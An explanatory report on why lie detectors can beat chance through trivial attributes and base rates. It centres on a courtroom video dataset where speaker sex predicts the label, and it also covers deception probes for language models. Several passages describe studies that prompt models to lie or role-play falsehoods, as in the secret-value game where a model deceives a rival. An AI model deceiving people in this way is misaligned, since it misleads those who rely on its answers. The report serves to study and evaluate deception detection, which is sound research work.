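# Is above-chance lie-detection accuracy meaningful when a trivial attribute predicts the label?

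## What does it mean for a lie detector to beat chance?

A lie detector is a method that labels a statement a lie or the truth, or scores how likely it is to be a lie. The best-known example is the polygraph, which records bodily responses such as heart rate and skin conductance. Most recent work is on software, which researchers test much as they test any classifier. They run it on statements they believe they know to be lies or truths and count how often it is right. If it is right more often than guessing would be, it beats chance.

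A lie detector beats chance when its output matches the labels, the recorded answers researchers score it against, more often than guessing would. It detects lies only if those matches come from deception cues, which are features of a statement or its delivery that differ because the speaker is lying, such as fewer details or a tenser voice. A detector can also beat chance by relying on a trivial attribute, a property that predicts the labels in a dataset without being a deception cue. The speaker's sex can be a trivial attribute, and so can the room where the speaker was filmed.

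Some lie detectors judge people, from video, voice or text. In *SVC 2026*, Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) report on a contest for video and audio detectors, whose organisers gave the teams measurements of facial movement and of the sound spectrum of the voice. Other detectors judge language models, the systems behind chatbots. These may read only what the model writes, or they may use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two probes and a second language model that read the first one's written reasoning and answer. Detectors of people and of language models are scored with the same arithmetic.

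### Scoring a detector

Measuring a lie detector's accuracy requires a set of labeled statements. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, gathered 41 such datasets containing 387,995 human statements and converted the original annotations (such as "imagined" and "recalled") to a single code, 0 for truthful and 1 for deceptive.

Researchers then divide the data into a training part and a test part. They train the software on the first part to link features with labels, and score it on the second. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) follows this routine for probes. Each example pairs what an auditor can see of the model (a query, the reply, perhaps some activations) with the right answer, and the probe is scored on examples left out of training. Many studies use cross-validation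 instead. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, repeat until each part has served once as the test, and average the results. Both routines keep a detector from scoring well by memorising individual statements, but they don't remove a trivial attribute, because a random division leaves the attribute in both the training and test data, with its link to the label more or less intact.

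An invented test of ten statements, four lies and six truths, illustrates the arithmetic. The detector gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 and labels it a lie if the score is 0.5 or above. For each statement, the table also shows which of two rooms the speaker sat in.

| Label | Room | Score | Detector's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| lie | B | 0.90 | lie |
| lie | B | 0.80 | lie |
| truth | B | 0.70 | lie |
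| lie | B | 0.60 | lie |
| truth | A | 0.55 | lie |
| truth | A | 0.40 | truth |
| truth | A | 0.35 | truth |
| lie | A | 0.30 | truth |
| truth | A | 0.20 | truth |
| truth | A | 0.10 | truth |

Counting the answers gives the scoring table:

| | Answer "lie" | Answer "truth" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Truths | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the label, which here is (3 + 4) / 10, or 70%. The share of lies caught is 3 / 4, or 75%, and the share of truths recognised is 4 / 6, or 66.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two shares, 70.8%, so it gives lies and truths equal weight however many there are of each.

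The last measure, AUC (also written AUROC), depends only on the order of the scores, not on the 0.5 cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth, with ties counting half. Four lies and six truths make 24 pairs. The lies at 0.90 and 0.80 each outrank all six truths, the lie at 0.60 outranks five, and the lie at 0.30 outranks two, so 19 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 19 / 24, or 0.79. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither lies nor truths tend to score higher, and an AUC below 0.5 means that truths do. Moving the cut-off to 0.75 would change the accuracy to 80%, with only half the lies caught, but would not change the AUC. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of probes, uses AUROC as its main measure for this reason.

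These numbers can differ widely on real data. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) reports a run in which an AI detector judged 268 statements, 20 of them lies. It caught 90% of the lies and recognised 31.9% of the truths. Its accuracy was therefore 36.2%, well below the 50% expected from a coin flip, but its balanced accuracy, calculated here from those two percentages, was about 61%. AUC can also mislead, because a detector can score above chance and still be of little use to someone who can tolerate few false alarms. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.57 and 0.72, all above the 0.5 expected by chance, for five deception probes tested on data unlike their training data. When the cut-off was strict enough to flag only 1% of honest cases, the same probes caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the deceptive ones.

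### Chance, the majority and the attribute

The chance level is the expected accuracy of guesses unrelated to the labels. For guesses made by flipping a fair coin, it is 50% whatever the mix of lies and truths, because on average half the guesses for each are correct.

The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the more common label. In the invented test, that means answering "truth" ten times, for 60%. This requires no information about the statements, and the baseline can be very high when one label is much more common. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a game-show dataset with 862 lies and 187 truths, so always answering "lie" would be right 82.2% of the time (calculated from the counts). Published detectors do not always beat the majority baseline. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026)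 pooled 3,653 text classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 83.6% where one label makes up 90% of the data, which is below the baseline. On one dataset in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), the majority baseline is 57% and logistic regression, a standard classifier, reaches 58%. It identified 85% of the lies but only 21% of the truths, for a balanced accuracy of 53% (calculated from those two rates).

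A detector can end up giving almost the same answer every time without anyone intending it. The runner-up in the contest that Zhu and colleagues organised had an accuracy of 57.62%, which looks respectable for the task. Its F1, which combines the share of lies caught with the share of "lie" answers that were correct, was 7.69 out of 100. On the organisers' definitions, these figures imply that it correctly answered "lie" for under 2% of all the clips, so nearly all its correct answers were "truth".

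Balanced accuracy solves this problem, since any constant answer scores exactly 50% on it. But an attribute-only rule, a classifier whose only input is the trivial attribute, can still score well above 50%. In the invented test, the rule is "lie if room B, truth if room A". It correctly labels three of the four lies and five of the six truths, for an accuracy of 80% and a balanced accuracy of 79.2%. (A real comparison would fix the rule on the training data. Choosing it from the test data, as here, inflates its score.) The detector's 70% therefore beats the coin and the majority baseline but is worse than a rule that uses only the speaker's room.

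Data from language models can be worse than this. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or in the role of someone who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. In the first version of their dataset, every false answer came with a role-play system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and every true answer with the ordinary one. An attribute-only rule based on the prompt would have scored 100% without using the answer, so a probe with a perfect score could be detecting only the prompt. The researchers noticed the problem themselves and point out that several earlier probes were trained on data with the same flaw.

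### The human benchmark

Reports on automatic lie detectors often compare their results with a human accuracy of 54%. That figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people with no equipment or training each judged 16 short messages, each from a different stranger. Across 292 groups of judges, mean accuracy was 53.98%, and group scores ranged from 31% to 73%. Judges correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which reflects a general tendency to believe people.

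Bond and DePaulo's 54% is a balanced accuracy, meaning the average of the share of lies and the share of truths that judges got right. In 343 of their 384 samples, half the messages were lies anyway, so 50% is the right baseline. With so many judgments, the four-point gap is certainly not luck, but it is small enough that people are still bad at spotting lies.

People may be able to do better than this figure, because the studies left out trained judges, polygraph records and systematic scoring of transcripts. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) puts accuracy at around 70% when people use evidence-based interviewing or scoring methods. Software that scores 60% on one dataset outperforms people only if people judged the same statements and did worse.

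*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compares two explanations for the low figure: people may rely on the wrong cues, or lies may offer few valid ones. The second would also matter for machines, because if lies leave little trace in a short video, a very high score on short videos needs an explanation other than deception cues.

### Where labels come from

A score can be no more trustworthy than its labels, which researchers get in several ways. Some instruct people to lie. In one video collection that Lin and colleagues describe, 80 participants each spoke about people they liked and disliked, twice truthfully and twice pretending the opposite. Others infer lies from events, as with 121 courtroom clips labeled using verdicts and exonerations. Others check statements against known facts. Cooney and colleagues did this for language models. They kept only trivia questions that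 a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then prompted it to lie about them.

Each method can produce wrong labels. A participant told to invent a story may borrow most of it from memory, and courts sometimes convict innocent people. Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, only 12.46% used fully verifiable labels, while 38.06% relied on participants having followed instructions.

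It can be unclear whether to label a language model's false statement as a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes three ways a false statement may fall short of deliberate deception: the model may be producing a trained reflex, it may be playing a part, or the prompt may have changed what it treats as true.

If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect lie detector agrees with only 90% of the labels. Cooney and colleagues warn that a perfect detector may fall short of a full score on their own testbeds for this reason. Wrong labels can also raise the score of a detector that responds to something other than lying. When the labels come from verdicts, software that picks up whatever sways a jury will match them even for defendants who told the truth and were convicted.

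### One score, two explanations

The invented detector had an AUC of 0.79. Eight of the 24 pairs compare a lie and a truth from the same room, and the detector orders four of these correctly, an AUC of 0.5. Its entire advantage came from pairs that compare a liar in room B with a truth-teller in room A. Ten statements are too few to settle the matter, but this pattern is what one would expect if the scores depended on the room (perhaps its light or echo) and had nothing to do with lying.

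Jayabahu (2026) found something similar with real probes in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In his game, a language model has a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He trained probes to read the true value, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true value always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the labels cannot show which one a probe reads. Two of the probes were 100% accurate on new ally conversations. When both were tested on one set of rival conversations, where the true value differs from the answer the model is supposed to give, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080, which is close to a perfect ranking in reverse.

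The reverse check is to test a detector on honest text that looks deceptive. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested existing deception probes on models that were being openly sarcastic, playing a game of wrong answers, or translating a deceptive line that someone had given them. The probes often flagged deception even though nobody was being deceived.

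## How did a rule based on the speaker's sex rival lie detectors on courtroom videos?

Many of the highest published scores for lie detection come from one small video dataset, Real-life Trial. It contains 121 clips of people speaking in or about criminal cases, 61 labeled as lies and 60 as truths. Clips of women are labeled "lie" far more often than clips of men, so answering "lie" for every woman and "truth" for every man would be right on 82 clips, or 67.8%. Several trained detectors have scored lower on the same clips.

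### How the clips got their labels

In *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (2015), Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues described how they built the collection. They wanted lies told by people with something to lose, because volunteers who lie on a researcher's instructions may feel little emotion about it. They searched the web for trial recordings with clear sound and a speaker whose face was visible most of the time. The clips average 28 seconds and show 56 speakers, 21 women and 35 men.

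The team based its labels on verdicts and police work. When a court had found a defendant guilty, the team took lies from that defendant and truths from witnesses in the same trial. Some suspects supplied both, since their denial of the crime counted as a lie and their answers about facts the police had confirmed counted as truths. Testimony in favour of a guilty suspect also counted as a lie. Statements by exonerees (people cleared after a wrongful conviction) counted as truths, and the team took these from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free such people. A speaker's role in the case is probably another trivial attribute that predicts the label, because lies tend to come from accused people and their supporters, and truths from witnesses and exonerees.

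Two annotators then recorded what the speakers did with their faces and hands. For each clip they picked the dominant behaviour in nine categories, such as eyebrows, gaze and head movement, which gave 40 yes-or-no features. They agreed about 75% of the time on the 56 clips they both coded, and split the rest.

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues tested their classifiers by training on 120 clips, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for every clip. A decision tree, which sorts clips by a chain of learned yes-or-no questions, reached 75.2% accuracy with words and gestures combined. A random forest, which pools the votes of many such trees, reached 76.0% with facial displays alone. Three people who watched the full clips averaged 56.5%, so the software seemed to do better than people on the same material.

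### Claims of up to 100%

Other teams soon reported much higher figures. In *Deception detection with machine learning*, Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues (2023) reviewed 81 papers published from 2011 to 2021, on this dataset and others. Reported performance ranged from 51% to 100% and exceeded 90% in 19 papers. In *AI Lie Detection*, a Stanford student project, Ryan counted 17 papers in that review that used the courtroom clips, more than for any other dataset. Six of the 17 reported an accuracy or AUC above 90%.

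*Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) lists the results reported on the courtroom clips. One team reported 99% accuracy from video alone and another 97.35%. A third reported 100%, in a paper whose method Camara and colleagues describe as vague. All three figures are far above the 54% that people average on the task, but Camara and colleagues doubt that results on so few clips would carry over to real use.

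Faulty testing may have considerably inflated some of the claimed accuracies. Ryan rebuilt a neural network that reads only the transcripts and had a published accuracy of 83.78%. With careful testing, his version scored 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. He then made several mistakes on purpose, such as choosing the network's settings on the test data and keeping the best of ten random divisions of the clips, and the score rose to 76%. Ryan acknowledges that a fault in his own set-up could explain the failed replication, so his results cast doubt on the published accuracy but don't refute it.

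The clips remain in use. Zhu and colleagues included them in the training data for their 2026 contest.

### Deriving the rule from the counts

The breakdown by sex comes from Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, a summary of a research project from 2020–21. He counted 76 clips of women, of which 64.5% were lies, and 45 clips of men, of which 26.7% were lies. Converting the percentages to whole clips gives this table:

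| | Lies | Truths | Total | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49 | 27 | 76 | 64.5% |
| Men | 12 | 33 | 45 | 26.7% |
| All | 61 | 60 | 121 | 50.4% |

The rule "a woman lies, a man tells the truth" is right on the 49 lies by women and the 33 truths by men, so on 82 clips. It catches 80.3% of the lies and recognises 55.0% of the truths, for a balanced accuracy of 67.7%. Its AUC is 0.677, the same figure, as always happens when a detector gives only two possible scores. (All these figures are calculated here from the counts.)

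A rule that uses only the speaker's sex can reach at most 67.8% accuracy on the full dataset. Always answering "lie" is right on 61 clips, always answering "truth" on 60, and the reverse rule on 39. A detector that scores above 67.8% must therefore be using other information.

The usual safeguards don't reveal the problem, because the labels are almost perfectly balanced overall. The majority baseline is 50.4%, and balanced accuracy barely differs from plain accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' overview of their training data, the ratio of lies to truths in the courtroom clips is 1.02. The ratio is 1.81 for women and 0.36 for men, an imbalance that shows up only when someone counts the labels separately for each sex.

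The imbalance between men and women remained after Camara and colleagues dropped poor footage, such as clips in which the speaker's face was hidden. Their percentages imply that the rule is right on 77 of the remaining 110 clips, or 70.0%. They also gave percentages for a second dataset, from an American talk show game in which celebrities describe a hidden object truthfully or falsely. There the women told the truth more often than the men, 53.3% of the time against 39.6%, so the courtroom rule would be right in only 43% of the rounds (calculated from their percentages). A real cue to deception should not reverse so easily. The courtroom imbalance more likely reflects which trials the researchers found and how many clips they took from each. By Ryan's count, two women, Jodi Arias and Andrea Sneiderman, supply 33 of the 76 clips of women. This concentration also matters when clips of one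 person end up in both training and test data.

A recent AI judge is less accurate than the rule. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* reports accuracies from 55.6% to 63.6% across six runs on trial data. Each run covered 244 lies and 240 truths, exactly four times the counts in the courtroom dataset, so the runs presumably used the same material.

### A detector trained only on sex

Lie detectors receive measurements of faces, movement or voice, not the speaker's sex, so the rule matters for them only if those measurements also reveal the speaker's sex. Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022) tested this in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection* by building a classifier that could use only the sex imbalance.

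The researchers took features that others had used for lie detection and trained a classifier on them to predict the speaker's sex instead of whether the speaker was lying. They ran it on test clips, changed every "female" prediction to "lie" and every "male" prediction to "truth", and scored the result against the real lie labels. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on the lie labels.

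Mambreyan's project summary gives results for seven standard algorithms that used the hand-annotated expressions. He calls these annotations micro-expressions. That term normally means very brief involuntary expressions, but the annotators recorded the dominant behaviour over a whole clip. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Algorithm | Trained on lies | Trained on sex | Gap in points |
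|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 72% | 63% | 9 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 72% | 60% | 12 |
| Linear support vector machine | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 73% | 63% | 10 |
| Random forest | 78% | 63% | 15 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| AdaBoost | 78% | 62% | 16 |

The classifiers trained on sex fall short of 67.8% because they sometimes get the sex wrong. Suppose a classifier recognises the speaker's sex in a share *s* of the clips and is equally reliable for liars and truth-tellers of both sexes. When it is right about the sex, its answer agrees with the rule, which is correct 67.8% of the time. When it is wrong, its answer agrees with the reverse rule, which is correct 32.2% of the time. Its expected accuracy is then

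0.678 × *s* + 0.322 × (1 − *s*).

Scores of 60% to 65% correspond to an *s* between 0.78 and 0.92. On that assumption, a list of frowns, nods and glances was enough to identify the speaker's sex in at least roughly four out of five clips. That seems surprisingly high, and the many clips of the same two women may have raised the figure.

Mambreyan and colleagues repeated the comparison with IDT (improved dense trajectories), a method that tracks many points from one video frame to the next and summarises their motion. The results were mixed:

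| IDT classifier | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on sex | 64.6% | 0.593 |
| Trained on lies | 57.4% | 0.693 |

They also looked at Bag-of-Lies, a dataset of 325 videos in which 35 volunteers described pictures and decided for themselves when to lie. It was also biased with respect to sex. Such an imbalance can arise even when nobody selects the clips, because men and women who choose when to lie may not lie equally often. Finally, they ran leading detection methods on a dataset without this bias, and the methods performed no better than chance.

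### Does sex explain the published scores?

Mambreyan and colleagues conclude that dataset bias "can" explain the results of recent detectors. Mambreyan's project summary goes further and reports no evidence that AI lie detection works at all. The experiments support the more cautious claim for some detectors but leave much unexplained.

The IDT result depends on the measure. The classifier trained on sex is 7.2 points more accurate than the one trained on lies, but its AUC is 10 points lower. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so the lie-trained classifier may have learned more than its 57.4% accuracy indicates. But its AUC of 0.693 is barely above the 0.677 that perfect knowledge of sex would give, so sex could account for nearly all of it.

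That is harder to say of the hand-annotated expressions. All seven algorithms did better when trained on lies than when trained on sex, by 9 to 16 points. Part of that gap arises because the classifiers trained on sex recognised it imperfectly, so the fairer comparison is with the 67.8% ceiling for perfect recognition. The lie-trained algorithms exceed that ceiling by 4 to 10 points, or roughly 5 to 12 clips. Sex alone cannot explain those extra clips, but other trivial attributes or actual deception cues might.

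Scores above 90% are even further above the ceiling. Mambreyan and colleagues describe their sex-based classifier as comparable to the state of the art, but 64.6% is far below 99%. Their ordinary IDT classifier also fell well short of the strongest published ones, since Camara and colleagues list another team's IDT result with an AUC of 0.899. The sex imbalance may well have contributed to such scores, but something else must have too, whether a fault in testing, another attribute of the clips or real signs of lying.

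A detector can also match the rule's total while giving different answers. Ngô, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identity Unbiased Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction*, designed one to rely on expression and head movement and to ignore fixed features such as face shape and skin. They tested it on speakers who were absent from the training data and reported an accuracy of 68% on 116 cleaned clips. They also published separate results for men and women, from which the approximate counts can be worked out:

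| | Lies caught | Truths recognised | Correct in total | Correct under the sex rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (70 clips) | 34 of 44 | 15 of 26 | 49 | 44 |
| Men (46 clips) | 6 of 12 | 24 of 34 | 30 | 34 |
| All (116 clips) | 40 of 56 | 39 of 60 | 79 | 78 |

The detector classifies only one more clip correctly than the rule, so accuracy alone shows almost no advantage. But the rule gives every woman the same answer and every man the same answer, so its balanced accuracy within either sex is exactly 50%. The detector's is about 67% among women and 60% among men, which suggests that it picked up something besides sex. The figure for men rests on only 12 lies, and neither figure shows whether the detector was picking up lying itself.

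### Counting each speaker once

The dataset's creators later switched from judging clips to judging speakers, in *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2022). They argued that a verdict concerns a person, and that nobody can be certain whether each clip contains a lie. They counted a speaker as deceptive after a guilty verdict and as truthful after an acquittal or exoneration, which assumes that the courts were right.

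They averaged each speaker's features across clips, trained on every speaker but one, and tested on the one left out. They counted 59 speakers, three more than in 2015. Eleven of the 23 women and 13 of the 36 men were deceptive. The sex rule is now right for 11 women and 23 men, or 34 of 59 speakers (57.6%). Always answering "truth" is right for 35 (59.3%). So most of the link between sex and label disappears when every speaker counts equally, including a woman with 21 clips.

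The best system nevertheless scored 83.05%, or 49 of 59 speakers, which sex cannot explain. It was a neural network that combined hand-annotated facial displays with variation in pitch and the lengths of speech and pauses. The score is probably somewhat inflated, because the team tried three classifiers on eight combinations of features and reported the best of the 24 results on the same 59 speakers. A fully automatic version reached 72.88%.

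Şen and colleagues also report that their systems outperformed people, who averaged 71.79% on full video. That comparison looks unreliable because the human average seems to come from far fewer speakers than the software's scores. The individual judges' scores, such as 61.53% and 76.92%, are impossible with 59 speakers but match 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13.

Much of the system's advantage comes from the hand annotation. With annotated facial displays alone, the three classifiers scored 76% to 81%. When software measured the facial movements instead, they scored 54% to 62%, close to the majority baseline. Şen and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the videos, and the software failed to find the speaker's face in four of them. The annotators may also have known the verdicts and been influenced by them. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues say that the people who judged the clips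 had no access to the labels, but they don't say this about the two who coded the gestures, and several of the trials were famous. Knowledge of the verdicts could not have influenced an automatic system, though, and Ngô and colleagues' automatic method came within three points of the best classifier that used hand annotation when they tested both on new speakers.

The gestures are not very stable cues. In 2015 the team found that repeated blinking was more common among truth-tellers than among liars. In 2022, using the same kind of annotation, they found the opposite and noted that this agreed with earlier research on liars.

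Speakers' words are also a clue to their role in the trial. Şen and colleagues found that "not" and "no" were among the strongest signs of a deceptive speaker, and they suggest that liars were denying accusations while truthful speakers were explaining past events. But innocent defendants also deny accusations, so a classifier that relies on these words may be separating defendants from witnesses, and it would still score well on this dataset.

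## How do base rates produce accuracy without any detection?

A base rate is the share of statements that are lies, in a whole population or within one group. Someone who knows the base rate can often do better than a coin flip without examining any statements, by always giving the more common label. The sex rule for the courtroom clips works the same way but uses two base rates, one for women and one for men.

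### Finley's tornado forecasts

A famous example comes from weather forecasting. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes in the spring of 1884. For each of 18 districts, usually twice a day, Finley predicted whether or not conditions favoured a tornado. His results were as follows:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
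|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that Finley would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, if he had forecast "no tornado" every time without studying the weather.

Finley's forecasts did contain information about tornadoes. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 warnings, whereas about two of 100 random warnings would have coincided with one. He still scored below the constant forecast, because on the 100 occasions when he issued a warning, the constant forecast was right 72 times and he was right only 28 times. A method can therefore be informative about a rare event and still be less accurate than a constant answer.

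### Comparing a test with the base rate

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) similarly argued that an efficient psychological test must allow more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They also complained that researchers almost never reported base rates, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a test met this standard.

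For lie detection, the comparison needs only a short formula, which Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, attributes to his work with Hee Sun Park:

accuracy = (share of lies caught × share of statements that are lies) + (share of truths recognised × share of statements that are truths).

A hypothetical detector that catches 75% of lies and recognises 75% of truths is 75% accurate whatever the base rate. Always answering "truth" is 95% accurate if 5% of statements are lies, and 75% accurate if 25% are. The detector is therefore more accurate than both always answering "truth" and always answering "lie" only when lies make up between 25% and 75% of the statements. Any detector is more accurate than a constant "truth" only if its correct accusations outnumber its false ones. Finley's tornado forecasts failed the equivalent condition, with 28 correct tornado predictions and 72 false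 alarms. The modern text classifiers that Loconte and colleagues pooled are also less accurate, on average, than a constant answer when one label makes up 90% of the data.

The formula also shows that accuracy can rise without any gain in skill. People who catch 47% of lies and recognise 61% of truths, the averages Bond and DePaulo found, would be right 60.3% of the time if 5% of the statements were lies and 48.4% of the time if 90% were. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) tested this prediction in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it. Accuracies from studies with different base rates are therefore hard to compare, even when the judges are equally good.

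### Each group has its own base rate

A trivial attribute divides the statements into groups with different base rates. The effect is easiest to see with odds, the number of lies set against the number of truths. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes this form:

posterior odds of a lie = group prior odds × likelihood ratio of the cues.

The group prior odds are the odds that a member of the group is lying, before anyone looks at the statement. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing these cues when a member of the group is lying, divided by the probability of seeing them when a member is telling the truth. A ratio of 2 means the cues are twice as common in lies as in truthful statements, and a ratio of 1 means they carry no information. A detector makes the fewest errors by answering "lie" whenever the posterior odds are above 1.

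In the courtroom clips, the prior odds of a lie are 49:27 for women and 12:33 for men, based on Mambreyan's published percentages. If the cues carry no information, the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The detector then labels every woman's clip a lie and every man's clip truthful, and it is right on 82 of the 121 clips, the 67.8% calculated earlier. It can reach this accuracy by recognising the speaker's sex, without detecting any sign of lying.

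Cues that do carry information have to overcome these prior odds. The table gives the probability of a lie, calculated from the formula, for several likelihood ratios:

| Likelihood ratio of the cues | Probability that a woman's clip is a lie | Probability that a man's clip is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (more common with truths) | 48% | 15% |
| 1 (no information) | 64% | 27% |
| 2 | 78% | 42% |
| 3 | 84% | 52% |

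The detector calls a man a liar only if his cues are more than 2.75 times as common with lies as with truths. It calls a woman a liar unless her cues are more than 1.8 times as common with truths as with lies. Cues that are twice as common with lies as with truths therefore lead to "lie" for a woman and "truth" for a man.

Guessing from the odds for each sex is the right way to minimise errors on these clips, so training can easily produce this strategy. Training rewards a correct answer equally whether it is based on sex or on a deception cue. Using the same odds elsewhere is risky because women and men may not lie at the courtroom dataset's rates in other settings.

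Prior odds matter most when cues are weak, and most cues to lying probably are weak. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that behaviours such as blinking and gaze aversion have almost no diagnostic value. A behaviour may accompany lies in one speaker and truths in another, so the differences nearly cancel out over many speakers. Levine is more hopeful about checking what people say against known facts. But a detector that sees only a face for half a minute can't check facts, and its likelihood ratios may often be close to 1.

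Some detectors receive the attribute directly. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) examines iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that planned to screen travellers for lies at land borders. Its lie detector used 38 features of each short video segment, including eye blinks, reddening of the face and the person's gender. The developers built their dataset from 32 people, 22 male and 10 female, who played truthful or deceptive travellers. The public documents did not explain how the developers assigned those roles. If men and women played deceptive travellers at different rates, the software could have learned each group's base rate of lying from the gender feature alone. A difference wouldn't prove that it did, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing how many men and women played each role.

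### When the group rates change

The accuracy of the sex rule depends entirely on the rates at which the two sexes lie. Suppose a share *f* of the statements come from women, women lie at rate *a* and men at rate *b*. The rule is right about women who lie and men who tell the truth, so its accuracy is

*fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*).

With equal numbers of women and men, this simplifies to 50% plus half the difference between *a* and *b*. In the courtroom clips, women lie 37.8 points more often than men, so the rule would score about 69% on equal numbers of each. If men lied more often than women, the rule would score below 50%.

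Now suppose that both sexes lie at the same rate *q*. The accuracy becomes

*fq* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.5, this is 50% whatever the share of women, because the rule is right about half of each group's statements. At other values of *q*, accuracy varies with that share. If 5% of statements are lies and 63% come from women, as in the courtroom clips, the rule's accuracy is about 38%. If only 20% come from women, its accuracy is 77%, even though sex is unrelated to lying in both cases. The rule reaches 77% because it labels most statements as true in a population where most statements are true. Always answering "truth" would be right 95% of the time.

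Experimenters can keep group rates equal by deciding who lies. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020), more than 1,500 people contributed statements in either a truthful or a deceptive condition, and the two conditions did not differ significantly in gender. They differed slightly in age, with means of 37.3 years for truth-tellers and 35.7 for liars. If ages follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a rule that calls younger people liars would be right about 53% of the time (calculated from the means and spreads). That is close to the 54% that people average when they judge lies, so even a small imbalance can matter when a detector's claimed advantage is a few points.

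### Three reasons an attribute can predict lying

An attribute may predict the label because of how researchers collected the statements. The courtroom clips are probably an example, since the choice of trials helped determine how many of the lies came from women. Camara and colleagues call for bigger, more diverse and less biased public datasets to address the imbalance. Size alone wouldn't help, because ten times as many clips from the same kinds of sources would probably have a similar proportion of lies in each group, and an algorithm could learn those proportions more reliably.

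There may also be a real difference between groups. Levine's summary of his research reports that most people lie infrequently and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so a speaker's identity can predict lying outside any dataset. But a person's base rate is the same for all of their statements, so it can't distinguish their lies from their true statements.

Suppose a witness lies in 60 of her 100 statements. Labeling every statement a lie is right 60% of the time, but wrong for all 40 true statements. An investigator with time to check only some witnesses might reasonably start with her, but would need something that varies between her lies and her truths to learn which statements are false. Similarly, even if women in trials really did lie in 64.5% of their statements, the sex rule would still misclassify all 27 truthful courtroom clips of women as lies, regardless of what the women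 said.

If lying changes an attribute, that attribute is a deception cue rather than a trivial one. The test is whether the attribute would differ if the same person told the truth in the same situation. Her voice might be less tense, but her sex would be the same. Some measurements reflect both kinds of attribute. Voice pitch depends on the speaker's sex and may also rise with tension, so a detector that uses raw pitch could learn the group base rate, a deception cue or both. Measuring each speaker's pitch relative to her usual pitch would remove much of the effect of sex.

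These explanations lead to different predictions. If the link comes from how the clips were collected, it should disappear or reverse when someone else collects new ones. If it comes from a real group difference, it may persist in similar populations but can't separate one person's lies from her truths. If it is an effect of lying, it should appear on average when each person's lies are compared with their truths, although Levine's point about individual speakers means it needn't appear in everyone.

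### When few people lie

Base rates also determine how often an accusation is right. Consider again the invented detector that catches 75% of lies and recognises 75% of truths, and suppose that it judges 1,000 travellers, 50 of whom are lying:

| | Called liars | Called truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Truth-tellers | 237.5 | 712.5 | 950 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

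In a group of 50 liars and 950 truth-tellers, only 37.5 of the 275 accusations are right on average, or about 14%. The odds formula gives the same answer. The prior odds of a lie are 50:950, or 1:19. An accusation is three times as likely for a liar as for a truth-teller (75% against 25%), so the posterior odds are 3:19, a probability of 3 in 22.

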